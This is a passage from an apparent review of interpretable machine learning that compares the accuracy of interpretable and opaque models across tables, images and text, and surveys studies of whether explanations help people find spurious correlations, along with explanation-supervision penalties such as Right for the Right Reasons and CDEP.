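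The paper also reports a test of whether people could read the results, in which 25 participants answered questions about how the hour affected predicted rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the curves and surfaces of a GAM with pairs. All participants saw the two models in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Even with CALM, which is meant to be interpretable, they got almost half the answers wrong.

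Other new designs are closer in accuracy to opaque models, but it is less clear that people can follow them. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) train a neural network and then break down its internal activity into a larger set of features, only some of which are active for any one case. For each feature, they look for a short rule that describes the cases in which it is strongly active, such as being unmarried, under 38 and below a certain level of education. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The table below gives macro F1 scores for four of their seven datasets. Macro F1 counts rare and common classes equally and has a maximum of 1.

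| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |

The gap between the readable models and XGBoost was small for credit risk and income, which are noisy problems, but much larger for gestures and forest cover. XNNTab nearly matched XGBoost on gestures, but it is at best partly interpretable because its rules only approximate what the network computes. For example, its rule about unmarried people under 38 covered 61% of the cases that strongly activated the corresponding feature. On forest cover, an average prediction used 115 active features. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but they acknowledge that they extract the rules after training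 and cannot always find one.

Eisenberg and colleagues' TICL³ has a similar limitation. It fits one linear model to the predictions that TabICLv2 makes across the whole table. For each new case, it uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training rows, then fits a second linear model to correct the first one's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by only 0.3 to 1.6 points and beat the EBM on all four collections. A reader can see how much each feature added to the score for a particular case. But TabICLv2 determined which rows counted as similar, and nobody can see how. A feature with a weight of zero may still have affected the prediction by influencing that choice.

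### Images: concepts and prototypes

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretable networks for images need not lose accuracy either. Their examples include concept bottleneck models and prototype networks. Both use a neural network to process the pixels but constrain how it reaches its final answer.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with training images in which people have labelled both the answer and a set of named concepts. For photographs of birds, the answer is one of 200 species, and there are 112 concepts, such as the colour of the wings or the shape of the beak. A network $g$ predicts the concepts from the image $x$. A second, much simpler model $f$ then predicts the species from those concepts alone:

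$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

A user can see which concepts led to the prediction. If the network has mistaken a black wing for a brown one, the user can correct that concept and get a new prediction. The user still cannot see how the network recognised the wing.

Developers can train the two parts separately, with $f$ learning from the true concept labels, or together, by minimising the error in the species plus a weighted error in the concepts. A standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The concept model misidentified 19.9% when Koh and colleagues trained its parts together and 24.0% when they trained them separately. When the task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, the concept model had a slightly lower error than the standard network. Radiologists use its concepts, such as bone spurs, to assign the grade, so the bottleneck left out little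 relevant information.

Koh and colleagues also tested how the models handled a change of background. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. Each species always appeared against the same type of scene in the training images, but against a different type in the test images. The standard network had an error of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the concept model. A network that predicts species directly can use the background as a shortcut. The background is less useful for predicting a concept such as black wings, because many species have them and they therefore appear against many backgrounds.

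This is some of the most direct evidence that an interpretability constraint can improve performance under a distribution shift. However, the concept model was still wrong almost half the time. It also learned from 112 extra labels per image that were not used to train the standard network, which may explain some of the improvement.

The concepts can also carry information that their names do not suggest, a problem called leakage. The network usually outputs a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. Suppose two species both have black wings, but the network gives "black wings" a probability of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. The second part of the model can use that difference to tell the species apart. A reader would think that the model relied on wing colour, when it relied on something else that the network had encoded in the probability, possibly the background.

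*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept scores do carry such extra information and that the obvious remedies do not fully remove it. Training both parts together makes leakage easier, because it rewards the network for any score that helps predict the species. Some of joint training's advantage in the bird experiment could therefore have come from leakage. If so, 24.0% is a fairer error estimate than 19.9% for a model that uses the concepts as people understand them.

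A prototype network needs no concept labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), which Rudin co-wrote, describes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. The network converts the new image into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. It compares every patch with ten stored prototypes for each bird species and records each prototype's best match. Every prototype corresponds to a patch from a training image, such as the head of a particular bird. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these matches, so the network can support its answer by showing which parts of the new bird resembled which parts of earlier ones.

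Chen and colleagues built their interpretable model on top of six standard image networks. Compared with the original networks, the interpretable versions ranged from 2.9 points more accurate to 3.5 points less accurate. The versions that gained accuracy used older, weaker networks, while those based on stronger networks lost accuracy. Even the largest loss is small compared with the accuracy gap between a single decision tree and a random forest on Breiman's images of digits.

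The network's measure of similarity may not match a person's judgement. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that image compression people barely notice could change which patches the network treated as similar. A heat map of the matching patch shows where the similarity is, but not whether it is based on colour, shape or texture.

### Text

*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict a customer's rating from the words of their review. It scored each model's interpretability and found that performance generally improved as interpretability fell, though in some cases an interpretable model was the better choice. Predicting a rating is a fairly easy language task, since words like "excellent" and "refund" reveal a lot by themselves. On harder tasks, such as answering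 questions or writing, no model that people can fully follow performs nearly as well as large language models.

### How a comparison can create or hide a gap

An interpretable model can look better or worse depending on how much researchers tune it and the model they compare it with. In the ratings that *TabAbax* reports for 98 classification tables in BeyondArena, the best version of a linear model scored 949, close to the 980 of LightGBM with its default settings. A researcher who tuned only the linear model would therefore report a near tie. But tuning LightGBM and combining several versions of it raised its rating to 1,143, high enough to beat the linear model about three-quarters of the time.

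*GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five additive models with six common ones on 12 tabular datasets, using each model's default settings or those its developers recommended. Kruschel and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later searched extensively for good settings instead. Default settings favour models that happen to have good defaults, though they treat all models alike in one sense.

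The settings can also reverse a ranking among interpretable models. IGANN's developers had reported that it could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and attribute the difference to the earlier study not letting the EBM use terms for pairs of features.

The best EBM rating in TabArena came from combining several versions of the model. Adding the log-odds from several GAMs gives another GAM, but averaging their probabilities does not, so the combined model may be harder to interpret than a single EBM.

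The choice of features can matter far more than the choice of model. Before their main comparison, Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran the same ten models with two more features, whether the person had a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and whether they had had a chest scan. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89, as many earlier studies had reported. But these diagnoses and scans often follow a heart attack, so they reveal the outcome the models are supposed to predict. Removing them reduced every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models without them. The researchers used medical knowledge to choose which features to remove before they fitted any model, so they did not find the problem by reading a GAM.

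Feature preparation can also narrow the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models. A developer who knows that commuters ride only on working days can add separate columns for the hour on working days and on days off, which lets a plain GAM represent the interaction. Opaque models need less of this preparation, so benchmarks that give every method the same unprepared columns tend to overstate the gap, but only for teams that know their subject.

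The size of the gap can also depend on the measure of performance. With the two suspect features included, TabICL's AUC was only 0.0006 higher than the EBM's. On a measure based mainly on what share of the people a model flags really had a heart attack, TabICL scored 0.429 and the EBM 0.421, a gap that is still small but more than ten times as large.

A model can also rank people accurately but give poor probabilities. Bin Tareaf and colleagues at first trained the EBM and most of the opaque models to give extra weight to the rare heart-attack cases. These models ranked people well but overstated their risk, with predicted probabilities off by more than 20 percentage points on average. TabICL, which used no such weights, was off by about 1 point. The EBM's error came from the weights rather than from its being a GAM, since retraining it without them reduced its average error to 0.3 points.

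### The gap by type of data

The table below gives the difference in accuracy between interpretable and opaque models in the studies that measured it. Most of the opaque models are weaker than the best now available, so the gaps are probably larger today, especially for images.

| Type of data | Difference in performance | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, noisy health survey | EBM's AUC 0.001 below the best model | Tuned models, 265,000 training rows | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
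| Tables with categories to predict | EBM from 0.1 points above to 2.0 below CatBoost, and 1.4 to 5.1 below TabICLv2 | No tuning, at most 1,600 training rows, no pairs in the EBM | Eisenberg and colleagues |
| Tables with numbers to predict | EBM's error 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's | Same limits | Eisenberg and colleagues |
| Forest cover | Decision tree's F1 score 0.10 below XGBoost | Seven classes, over 580,000 rows | Elhadri and colleagues |
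| Bird photographs, concepts | 2.4 to 6.5 points less accurate | 112 concept labels per image | Koh and colleagues |
| Bird photographs, prototypes | 2.9 points more accurate to 3.5 less | Depends on the underlying network | Chen and colleagues |
| Bird photographs with changed backgrounds | Concept model 14.5 points more accurate | Each species had its own background in training | Koh and colleagues |
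| Customer reviews | Interpretable models usually less accurate | Predicting ratings from text | Atrey and colleagues |

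## Whether people who inspect a model find its faults

Most of these accuracy comparisons ran each method on a fixed dataset, so they leave out the benefit that matters most to Rudin, that people who can follow a model find and repair its faults. Several research groups have tested parts of this claim by giving people models with known faults. People's success at finding the faults depended heavily on whether they already had some idea what to look for.

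### The LIME studies

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a post hoc method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a document, and records how the opaque model's output changes. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and displays the words or image regions with the largest weights.

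Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, those for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

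This is a large change, but every student saw the photographs twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some students might have thought of snow anyway. Snow is also easy to see and name, and the two mistakes were a strong clue.

A second study comes closer to testing Rudin's claim because it measured the repaired model's accuracy. The task was to tell posts in a newsgroup about atheism from posts in a newsgroup about Christianity. The posts contain author names and headers that identify the newsgroup but would not help classify other text, so Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject as a separate test. A classifier trained on the original posts was right 94.0% of the time on held-out posts but only 57.3% of the time on the web pages. When the researchers themselves removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy fell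 to 88.6% on the posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who looked only at accuracy on held-out posts would therefore have chosen the original classifier, which did worse on the web pages.

They then asked online workers with no expertise in machine learning to repair the original classifier. Each worker saw explanations of ten predictions, with ten words in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten people did the first round, five more worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. The workers' changes made the classifiers clearly more accurate on the web pages, which the workers never saw. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words, 174 of which were chosen by at least half the workers.

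So people can improve how an opaque model generalises by reading explanations of it, at least when its fault is relying on words that look out of place. Ribeiro and colleagues don't show how well the workers would have done with a plain list of common words, but they cite earlier work in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed the problem.

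### How the hospital signal came to light

In their 2018 paper on a pneumonia network, Zech and colleagues found the hospital signal mainly by means other than explanations. The network is nevertheless often cited, including by Rudin, as an example of a fault that explanations revealed. Rudin describes it as relying on portable scanners, but the 2018 paper presents this only as something that a pneumonia network could learn.

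They began by testing networks at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. A network trained on images from the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained on images from Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. After these tests, they ran the experiments described earlier, which used a network to identify the hospital and varied the pneumonia rates.

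Zech and colleagues made heat maps only of the network that identified the hospital, so the maps show which cues were available to the pneumonia network, not which ones it used. When they divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average. Covering the metal token in the corner would therefore not have removed the signal.

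Another cue within Mount Sinai was the department where an X-ray was taken. A network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so this cue could have misled a pneumonia network. The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. They had to look through the images themselves to notice that the emergency department's were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text.

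### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In the wolf study, Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow before they showed anyone an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested whether explanations help users who don't already know about the spurious signal. They trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and recognising dog breeds. In each task they planted an artefact in the training images of one class. The artefact was a small tag with the hospital initials "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

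To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they took images that it did not assign to the affected class $j$, added the artefact and counted how many predictions changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big(f(x \text{ with artefact}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older children makes a network label 90 of them "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

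They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network using three measures. The known-signal measure checks how closely a faulty network's explanation for an image with the artefact matches a correct one, which highlights only the artefact. The cause-for-concern measure compares the explanations of a faulty and a normal network on an image without the artefact. If the explanations look alike, a user who has only ordinary images will see nothing wrong. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on an image with the artefact. If the explanations look alike here, the normal network will appear faulty too.

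For heat maps, they scored similarity on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four heat-map methods on the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
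| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they hardly showed the blur at all. They also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the earlier test of whether heat maps reflect the model, was the best at showing a known tag, but its maps for faulty and normal networks were very similar on images without the tag.

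The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 on cause for concern with the tag, so their maps of faulty and normal networks did differ on ordinary images. That difference would be little help to a developer, who usually has no normal version of the network for comparison and wouldn't recognise a faulty heat map without knowing what a correct one looks like.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, the scores gave no sign of a fault. The second method ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction. It could expose the tag only if the user happened to examine the prediction for an image that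 had one.

Finally, the researchers asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median answers were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
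|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the possible signals and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had not been warned, but their figures are slightly more favourable. In that group, heat maps and TCAV lowered the median for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left it at 4 for the normal one. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, but a median of 3 would not keep a faulty model out of use. The influential training images made people equally doubtful about both models, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

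### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that explanations often contain plenty of information about unknown spurious correlations. They replaced the human user with a second classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal network.

Their starting point was a result from information theory. If half the explanations come from faulty networks, the lowest average loss that any such classifier could achieve, measured in bits, is

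$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{faulty}, \text{normal})$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce exactly the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice, few of the trained classifiers came close to this limit, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead. A score of 0.5 is guessing. This allows a direct comparison between heat maps and other explanations, which the three measures used by Adebayo and colleagues do not.

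For each artefact (a small square, a stripe or random noise), Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations of the other 30. On flat shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time from heat maps and 80% to 89% from influential training images. On three-dimensional shapes, it identified faulty networks from heat maps at least 98% of the time, even for images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the affected class. The researchers point out that a person would see nothing suspicious in the heat maps for those images.

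The two studies are compatible because the classifier had a great advantage over the people. It was trained on thousands of explanations labelled with the right answer, and the faulty networks in the test had the same fault as those in training. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had no such examples. The fault was "unknown" only in the sense that the artefact could be missing from the image being examined. A developer using this method would first have to train many networks with the fault, and so would already have to suspect it. Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on one artefact could detect another, an ability that would be much more useful.

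### People reading interpretable models

Heat maps are incomplete, so Rudin could reply that these failures support her case for models whose whole computation people can read. Bell and colleagues' survey tested whether people understood such models, but not whether they could find mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both understanding and the ability to find mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

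In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Most of them had help from a linear regression model, which used either two features or eight. Some saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, so only the presentation of the model varied. After practising on ten apartments, each of these participants guessed what the model would predict for twelve more, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

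People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more inclined to follow it when it was right. On the last two apartments, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment, and their other two experiments support this. When people gave an estimate before seeing the model, those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. When the screen displayed a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. The participants were not experts, and they were correcting single predictions,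 which is easier than repairing a model. Even so, the experiments show that someone can understand how a model works and still overlook a case it handles badly.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a trained model and a tool for interpreting it. Six had a GAM, and five had boosted trees with SHAP attributions. The models used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and the researchers had planted several common faults in the records. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as analysts sometimes do when values are missing. As a result, the predicted chance of a high income jumped at age 38.

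The researchers asked each person about the relationship between age and income, which should have drawn attention to the jump, but only four of the 11 identified the problem. Three noticed that the data recorded education twice in different forms, three that the bands for working hours were arbitrary, and only one that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. The participants did better on broader questions. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight could suggest improvements after looking at 20 misclassified people.

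In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and some did so when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced people made this mistake less often. Kaur and colleagues think some people trusted the tools simply because they were publicly available and produced charts.

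The 2020 study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether people did better with the tools than without them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They asked 119 people with machine-learning experience to explore a dataset and a model and answer questions about them. One group used ordinary code without an interpretability tool. Others had charts of a GAM, SHAP charts of an opaque model or one of two interactive dashboards. People with the charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the group without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

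Kaur and colleagues explain this by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart gives them one quickly, so they stop looking. The researchers had hoped interactive dashboards would encourage more careful thought, but people who used them also gave inaccurate answers and found the work harder. People who answered accurately tended to have low confidence and be sceptical of the tool, and previous experience did not prevent mistakes.

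This study is the most direct evidence against the idea that readable models help people find faults, because the group without interpretable output understood the data and model better than those with it. But the participants had no stake in the result and did not have to repair anything. A readable model may well help people who know the subject and have to act on the predictions, as Con Edison's engineers did, and still mislead a data scientist who has an hour to examine an unfamiliar table.

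### Equally accurate GAMs that tell different stories

Even a careful expert can read a GAM correctly and draw the wrong conclusion about the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets. The four best kinds had average AUCs within 0.002 of one another, but their curves could differ greatly. On the Broward County reoffending data, a GAM made from smooth curves (AUC 0.743) showed a strong effect of race, while a version of the EBM that uses few features (AUC 0.745) showed almost none.

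The difference comes from how the algorithms divide credit between related features. An ordinary EBM adds small trees to each feature in turn, so every feature can contribute to the prediction. The version with few features adds each tree to the feature that reduces the error most. If a strong feature such as postcode is correlated with race, the model can attribute race's effect to that feature instead. A reader who checks the race curve will then find it flat and may conclude that the model is unbiased, although its predictions still depend on race through the other feature.

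Chang and colleagues found that using few features could also make predictions worse for small groups. On census data about income, the version with few features had a 5% higher loss than the ordinary EBM overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The curves would not have shown a reader this difference.

The choice of algorithm also affects whether errors in the data are visible. Intensive care staff had usually not measured how well healthier patients' lungs supplied oxygen to the blood, and the dataset used the average value, 332, for the missing measurements. The EBM's curve showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, much like the jump that Kaur and colleagues planted at age 38. The GAM made from smooth curves could not bend sharply enough to show the drop, and it underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values.

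The EBM's curve for blood pressure also dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, so Chang and colleagues inferred that patients just above each one had received more aggressive care. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve with no thresholds, tree-based GAMs still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. An expert could therefore mistake an artifact of the algorithm for an effect of treatment, and should be equally cautious about the jumps at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model.

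Correlated inputs cause a similar difficulty. In an artificial example that Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, analyse, the outcome depends on three inputs:

$$y = 2x_1^2 + x_5^3 + 2\sin(x_6) + \text{noise}, \qquad x_5 = x_3^2 + \text{a little noise}$$

Since $x_5$ is almost determined by $x_3$, a GAM can use either. A model with $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ had an average error of 0.528, and one with $x_3$ in place of $x_5$ had an error of 0.539. Each model's curves accurately show how that model works, but they imply different things about what causes $y$. If $x_5$ were a symptom and $x_3$ a quirk of one hospital's record-keeping, the first model would look sound and the second would look faulty. A team that trained only the first would not learn about the quirk. Zhang and colleagues, like Rudin and her colleagues, recommend giving experts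 several good models to compare instead of one.

### Finding faults without reading the model

Developers can also look for faults without anyone understanding the model, most obviously by testing it on data from another source. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* describes networks trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and X-rays of healthy people from another. When the researchers replaced the healthy X-rays with ones from a third collection, one network put almost every image in the same class, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Each class in the training data came from a single collection, so the network may have learned to recognise the collections instead of the disease.

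A test like this measures generalisation directly, but it requires suitable data from elsewhere and does not reveal the cause of a failure. It can also be too small to show whether performance really fell. The Mount Sinai pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.802 on Mount Sinai's own X-rays and 0.756 on Indiana's, but Indiana had so few positive cases that Zech and colleagues could not distinguish the drop from chance. A model would also pass the test if it relied on a shortcut that works everywhere, such as the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

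Another approach is to break down the results on existing test data by subgroup. The pneumonia network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score was higher because it includes comparisons between a patient with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and one without it at the NIH. Knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank such a pair correctly, but it doesn't help rank two patients from the same hospital. This calculation would have revealed the problem without a heat map or images from a third hospital, but someone has to think of splitting the results by hospital, and the records have to include each image's source.

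Developers who already suspect that a model relies on a particular cue can test this by changing the input. To compute their spurious score, Adebayo and colleagues add a tag to the input and count the predictions that change. This test needs no explanation method and works for a blurred background, which heat maps mostly missed. Heat maps were most reliable when the user already suspected a visible artefact, but in that situation the direct test gives a clearer answer.

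Researchers used a test of this kind to find a well-known shortcut in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that models could often give the right answer when shown only one of the sentences, so they must have been using accidental patterns in how people had written the examples. Researchers then made harder datasets, filtered out examples that allowed the shortcut and changed the training procedure. Some of these changes produced models that avoided the shortcut. Lee and colleagues support using interpretability to evaluate models, but they acknowledge that people often discover such problems by chance or intuition.

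All of these tests have a version of the weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found in explanations, because someone must choose which hospital, subgroup or cue to examine. Automated searches are meant to remove that step. Adebayo and colleagues tried one that cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a possible concept with TCAV. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur. They also mention a method by Plumb and colleagues that looks for patterns a model relies on, works out which are spurious and alters the training data to reduce the model's reliance on them.

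Inspection is most useful for suggesting what to test. LIME's explanations made many more students think of snow, and the EBM's curve led its readers to the value 332. A team can then test the suspicion by changing the input, and test the repair on data from another source. Lee and colleagues say that an interpretation can guide repairs only if an experiment could prove it wrong. For example, "the model uses the tag" can be tested because it implies that removing the tag will change the predictions.

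Few of these studies went on to repair any faults. Lee and colleagues cite the concept bottleneck models for arthritis, which became significantly more accurate when experts corrected their concepts. Each correction fixes the prediction for one patient and leaves the model unchanged. The corrections also depend on a list of concepts that rarely suits another task. Among the studies described here, only Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup experiment had people read explanations and change what a model could learn, and then tested the new model on data from elsewhere. It succeeded, but the faults were individual words that anyone could recognise and delete.

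## Whether training a model on approved reasons makes it generalise better

In the newsgroup experiment, people repaired a classifier by removing misleading words from its data. Explanation supervision keeps the data unchanged and penalises the model during training for relying on features people have marked as irrelevant. If this works as intended, human judgement about acceptable reasons improves generalisation directly, and nobody has to interpret the finished model.

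### How the penalty moves weight between features

Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed the method in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The loss given earlier is the ordinary classification loss $E$ plus the penalty $\lambda P$ and a term $\mu R$, where $R$ is the sum of the squared parameters. With the derivative written out,

$$P = \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \right)^2$$

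where $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in example $n$, $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 for marked features and 0 for the rest.

Suppose that a pneumonia model has two features. The valid one, $x_1$, is 1 if the lungs look cloudy and −1 if they look clear. The spurious one, $x_2$, is 1 if the ward's printed label is on the image and −1 if it is not. Both match the diagnosis for every training patient. The model gives pneumonia the probability

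$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)}}$$

The derivative of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-2p)\,w_2$. If someone has marked the label as irrelevant, each patient adds the square of this derivative, $(1-2p)^2 w_2^2$, to $P$. The table compares three models.

| Weights | Classification loss per patient | Penalty per patient | Probability given to the right diagnosis when the label is misleading |
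|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1 = 1,\ w_2 = 2$ | 0.049 | 3.28 | 27% |
| $w_1 = 1.5,\ w_2 = 1.5$ | 0.049 | 1.84 | 50% |
| $w_1 = 3,\ w_2 = 0$ | 0.049 | 0 | 95% |

The models make identical predictions on the training patients, so $E$ is the same for all of them. $R$ is lowest for the model that splits the weight equally, so only the penalty favours putting all the weight on the lungs.

The penalty is also zero whenever $p$ is 0.5, so a model can satisfy it by predicting 0.5 for everybody. Ross and colleagues found that their network did no better than guessing when $\lambda$ was too large.

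Developers can't choose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out data, as they usually would, because a model that ignores the label may score lower on images from the same hospital. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until $E$ and $\lambda P$ are about equal, which gave the highest accuracy in their test.

### From planted shortcuts to skin cancer

Ross and colleagues first tried the penalty on shortcuts they had planted themselves. They added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In training, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in testing it was random. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as on digits without squares.

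They also combined flower measurements with tumour measurements, so that either set could predict the class. An ordinary network was right 92% of the time, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with the penalty was almost equally accurate in both cases.

Marking every example may not be necessary. In an artificial task with two equally good rules, the network always learned the same one without marks. Marking about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

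Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied a real shortcut in *Interpretations are Useful*. In a public collection of skin images, about half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancers did. They used a different explanation method, which splits the network's output into a part due to a chosen group of pixels and a part due to everything else. Their penalty, CDEP, pushes the part due to the chosen pixels towards zero. A program could find the patches by looking for regions whose colour was unlike skin, so people didn't need to mark each one.

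| Training method | AUC on test images without patches | AUC on all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the training images that had patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, but by very little. Discarding the training images with patches gave half of the improvement on images without patches, and required no explanations. The older penalty made the network much worse, but Rieger and colleagues could not tune it properly because it needed so much memory.

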